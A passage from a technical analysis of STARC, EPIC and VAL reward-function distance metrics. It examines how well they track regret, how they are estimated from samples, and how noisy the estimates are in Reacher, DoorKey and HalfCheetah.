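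Distances without normalisation correlate much less with regret because random scaling dominates the comparison. None has a correlation above 0.333, and the highest for VAL is 0.171.

Distances can also track regret poorly when the rewards are divided by a weighted norm and then compared with an unweighted one. For VALPotential with the weighted L1 norm followed by plain L1, the correlation is −0.035. The sparse rewards are a likely cause. On average, a sparse reward has fewer than one non-zero entry on a likely transition, and about four in ten have none. The weighted norm of such a reward is close to zero, so dividing by it makes the entries on unlikely transitions enormous. A small share of extreme distances is enough to destroy a correlation. EPIC is less vulnerable because it averages over all transitions, which spreads the rare rewards onto likely transitions. Its correlation with the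 same combination of norms is 0.749.

For VAL, these results favour L1 for both steps, at least in environments like these, which have no rarely visited states. One episode in 32 starts in each state, and about one state–action pair in six is likely to lead to it. A flat norm is therefore reasonable here, and its main weakness cannot appear as it did earlier with state z, which the agent visits once in a thousand episodes.

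The experiment also does not try normalising by the range, which would have taken little extra computation because the procedure already finds the best and worst policies when it calculates regret. It omits the minimal canonicalization too, so it does not test the standard metric that Skalse and Abate use for theoretical work.

### Regret between best policies is not worst-case regret

The theorems concern the worst switch between any two policies, while the experiment measures only the loss between two optimal ones. For example, R1 and the reward function (0, 3, 2, 0) share the optimal policy MS, so the experiment would record zero regret. But a mixture of SS and MS earns 1.2 under R1 while MM earns 0, and both earn 3 under the second reward function. An agent that optimises the second reward function may therefore switch from the mixture to MM and lose 1.2 under R1, which is 80% of the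 range of R1. The VAL distance with L2 for both steps is 0.78, which looks too high compared with the measured regret but reasonable compared with the worst case.

For R1 and R2, the experiment's measure is 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5, while the worst-case regret is 1 in both directions. A distance that tracked worst-case regret perfectly would therefore not have a correlation of 1 in this experiment. The published correlations could understate or overstate how well each distance tracks worst-case regret, which is the quantity in the theorems.

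Skalse and colleagues could have measured the worst case directly by solving a linear programme over two occupancy measures, which has 256 unknowns in these environments. This would also have avoided the noise from estimating each policy's return by simulating one episode from each of the 32 states. In an environment this small, they could have computed the returns exactly.

The appendix's definition of the second regret also seems to contain a slip. The range of the reward function at a given step should be calculated using that function's worst policy, but the appendix uses the worst policy for the last reward function in the series. If the code does the same, the range is too small at earlier steps and the second regret is too large.

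### Estimating a distance from samples

In a large or continuous environment, we cannot list all the transitions, so we have to estimate both the canonical rewards and the norms. Skalse and colleagues recommend VAL for this and describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Choose a policy π, such as the uniform policy, and keep it fixed throughout.
2. For each of the two reward functions, train a neural network to predict V^π. The agent follows π, and after each step from s to s′ the network moves its prediction for s towards the reward plus γ times its prediction for s′.
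3. Pick a state s and an action a, draw next states from the environment, and average R(s,a,S′) − V^π(s) + γ·V^π(S′) over them.
4. Repeat the third step for many states and actions, and use the results to estimate the norms and the distance.

The last step works because a norm is an average in disguise. For a vector v with n entries, and an entry i drawn uniformly at random,

L_p(v) = n^(1/p) · (E|v_i|^p)^(1/p).

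The factor n^(1/p), where n is the number of transitions, appears once in the normalisation and once in the distance, so it cancels if both use the same norm. The method therefore also works when n is infinite. If the two norms differ, a factor that depends on n remains. It is the same for every pair of reward functions in one environment, so it does not change their ranking, but it prevents comparisons between environments. L∞ is a special case because its estimate is the largest value in the sample, which can be too low but never too high.

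For L2, the Pearson distance that EPIC uses can replace the last step if both sets of canonical rewards have mean zero. VAL's outputs have mean zero when the policy is uniform and actions are drawn uniformly. Otherwise, we can subtract the mean, which is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential, so the result is still a valid canonicalization function.

#### What must be known about the dynamics

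The procedure needs only sampled transitions, not a formula for the transition probabilities. Skalse and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning always provides such samples, so they do not consider the dependence on the dynamics a meaningful limitation.

This works for simulators that can return to a chosen state. The third step needs several next states from the same state and action, but a physical robot or a log of past behaviour usually supplies only one. One is enough if the environment is deterministic. Otherwise, using the single observed next state gives the output of VALPotential for that transition. Since the environment generates each next state with its true probability, an average over the log estimates a weighted norm. Ordinary logged data therefore gives VALPotential with weighted norms, if the states and actions in the log are spread evenly. In the random environments,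 this distance has a correlation with regret of 0.867 when both steps use weighted L1 and 0.845 when both use weighted L2, so the loss is small on average, though the guarantee no longer holds.

### Noise in the Reacher environment

Skalse and colleagues tested the sampling procedure in Reacher, a deterministic simulation in which a two-jointed robot arm moves its fingertip to a target. The state has 11 continuous dimensions, the action has 2, and the discount rate is 0.99. They used VAL with the uniform policy and L2 for both steps. The true reward is the negative distance to the target, minus a penalty for large actions. They compared this reward with four others: a potential-shaped copy, a version with a weaker second target, a random linear function of the transition, and the negated true reward.

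When both steps use L2, a distance d corresponds to a cosine of 1 − d²/2 between the two canonical rewards. The table gives this cosine for each estimate.

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Implied cosine | Correct distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-shaped copy | 0.897 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Second target added | 1.257 | 0.21 | probably 0.2 or less |
| Random | 1.378 | 0.05 | about 1.41 |
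| Negated | 1.706 | −0.46 | 2 |

The estimated distances rank the rewards as expected, but their values are badly off. The shaped copy has the same policy ordering as the true reward, so its distance should be 0, but the estimate is 0.897. Skalse and colleagues say that the estimates are larger than the true distances, probably because the estimate sums absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That does not explain why the estimate for the negated reward is too small.

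Errors in the canonical rewards explain both ends. Suppose each estimated canonical reward is the correct one plus an error, and the errors are unrelated to each other and to the correct rewards. The errors add length to both vectors but, on average, nothing to their dot product. The cosine therefore shrinks towards zero by some factor k between 0 and 1, and the estimated distance becomes

√(2 − 2k·cos θ),

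where θ is the true angle. This pulls every distance towards √2, the value for unrelated rewards. In Reacher, k is 0.60 for the shaped copy and 0.46 for the negated reward, so the errors are about as large as the canonical rewards themselves.

Small errors in the value estimate mostly affect small distances. In the two-state example, R3 has V(x) = −3.5. If the estimate is 5% off, at −3.325, the VAL output for R3 becomes (−0.3375, 0.075, 1.25, −1.1625), and its distance from R1 rises from 0 to 0.116. The same error in the output for −R3 lowers its distance from R1 only slightly, from 2 to 1.997. An estimated distance near zero is therefore hard to obtain even when two reward functions are equivalent.

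The value network is the most likely source of the errors. At γ = 0.99, a state's value can be up to a hundred times a typical reward, so a 1% error in the value can be as large as the reward. Equal errors in the values of the current and next states mostly cancel in VAL's formula, but any difference between them remains. Drawing more transitions in the last step does not reduce this error, because it comes from training the network.

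The second target shows how misleading the estimates can be. It adds only 0.2 times the distance to another point. If the advantages for that distance, before scaling, are no larger than those of the true reward, the added term can rotate the canonical reward by at most about 12 degrees. The STARC distance would then be at most about 0.2, far below the estimate of 1.257. A correct ranking of four rewards from single estimates is therefore weak evidence that the method would rank subtler errors correctly. The paper gives no distances for two other reward functions described in its appendix, one that differs from the true reward only on impossible transitions and one that rewards the same target with a peak of a different shape.

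Estimates this noisy make the regret bounds unusable. The correct distance here is zero, but the estimate is 0.9, which is far too large to guarantee anything. Every test can include a shaped copy of the true reward as a control. If a learnt reward is no farther from the true reward than the control is, the test has found no error in it. We can also train two networks for the same reward function and measure the cosine between the resulting canonical rewards, which estimates how much the noise shrinks the cosines. If the errors are independent, we can then correct the other cosines.

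Another option is to estimate values with a method that is linear in the reward, such as least-squares temporal-difference learning, which fits the values as a weighted sum of fixed features. On the same data, it gives exactly opposite outputs for a reward and its negation, so their distance is 2 whatever the errors are. It also cancels shaping exactly if the potential is a weighted sum of the features. The random potentials in Reacher are linear functions of the state, so they qualify if the features include the state's coordinates and a constant. Both ends of the scale, 0 for shaping and 2 for negation, would then be correct, although errors shared by the two reward functions could still distort the distances in between.

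### A later test in two other environments

Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, tested a STARC metric as a baseline for their own measure of reward quality. They used two environments: DoorKey, a grid world where the agent must pick up a key and open a door to reach the goal, and HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged runner is rewarded for moving forwards. They compared the true reward with a potential-shaped copy, with versions that add a small or large bonus for a second goal, and with an uninformative reward (constant in DoorKey, random in HalfCheetah). They describe the STARC metric only as the best-performing specification, so it is unclear which norms they used.

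| Compared with the true reward | DoorKey | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-shaped copy | 1.32 | 0.67 |
| Small second goal | 1.66 | 0.25 |
| Large second goal | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| Uninformative reward | 1.60 | 1.89 |

In HalfCheetah, the shaped copy should be at distance zero from the true reward, but its estimated distance is larger than that of the version with a small second goal. The ranking is therefore wrong, although it was correct in Reacher despite the noise. In DoorKey, the uninformative reward is closer to the true reward than both versions with a second goal.

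The DoorKey result for the constant reward shows a separate defect in the estimation. A constant reward is trivial, so its distance from the true reward should be exactly 1 if both steps use the same norm. However, the estimated canonical form of a trivial reward is never exactly zero, and dividing it by its small norm scales the leftover noise up to a reward with norm 1. To prevent this, we can treat a reward as trivial if the ratio of its canonical form's norm to its original norm is no larger than the estimation error.

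DoorKey is also a difficult case for VAL with the uniform policy, if that is what the baseline used. An agent that acts at random rarely reaches the key, the door and the goal in order, so almost every state has a value close to zero. The canonical reward is then tiny in most of the environment, and errors in the value network can easily be larger than it. The theory also requires the reward to be a function of s, a and s′, but the true reward in DoorKey falls with the number of steps taken, so it meets this requirement only if the state includes a clock.

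Wang and colleagues are wrong to blame the results partly on an "unbounded scale" of STARC, because two rewards normalised to length 1 are at most 2 apart when the distance uses the same norm, and all eight estimates are below 2. They are right in their main complaint, that the estimate does not recognise a shaped copy. This is a problem with the estimate rather than the metric, but researchers can only use the estimate in an environment of this size.

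Wang and colleagues' own measure, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, does not use value functions for the candidate reward. It generates a sequence of policies that should improve from poor to expert, estimates each policy's return under the candidate reward by simulation, and checks whether the candidate ranks the policies in the same order. Shaping does not affect this ranking, and the true reward and its shaped copy both score 0.98 in DoorKey and 0.987 in HalfCheetah. The measure checks only the policies in the sequence, so a high score does not rule out bad behaviour elsewhere, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is closer to a necessary condition for a good reward than a sufficient one. They also did not measure regret. They assumed the five rewards were in descending order of quality because they had designed them that way, and we can be sure of the correct distances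 only for the true reward, the shaped copy and the constant.

Their measure needs demonstrations or comparisons but not the true reward function. STARC, EPIC and DARD distances all take that function as an input, but it is unavailable in most applications. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends these distances for offline evaluation on data sets that include the true rewards, where they remove the need to train a policy.

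### Distance and the performance of trained agents

Even an accurate distance may not predict how well an agent performs after training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines methods that repeatedly propose a reward function, train an agent on it and revise it. The paper reports the EPIC distance between the best reward of each round and the benchmark's reference reward on ten robot-arm tasks (MT10) and a set of MuJoCo control tasks. The rewards were much closer to the reference than would be expected by chance, but they did not get closer from round to round, even though the agents improved. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on MT10 and +0.08 on MuJoCo, and it reached ±0.4 on individual tasks.

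Some of this may be due to EPIC or to the way the study estimated it. The transitions came only from a competent policy, so the distance captures little about states that such a policy avoids. Each round also contributed only its best reward, which leaves less variation to correlate than in the random environments, where the 16 steps are meant to spread the distances out.

However, a STARC metric would share the most important limitation. It measures how far two reward functions disagree about which policies are better, and it ignores potential shaping by design. Shaping can make a task much easier to learn by rewarding progress towards a distant goal, so two reward functions at distance zero can still differ greatly in how quickly an agent learns from them. A distance that depends only on the policy ordering is therefore not enough to predict the score after a fixed amount of training.
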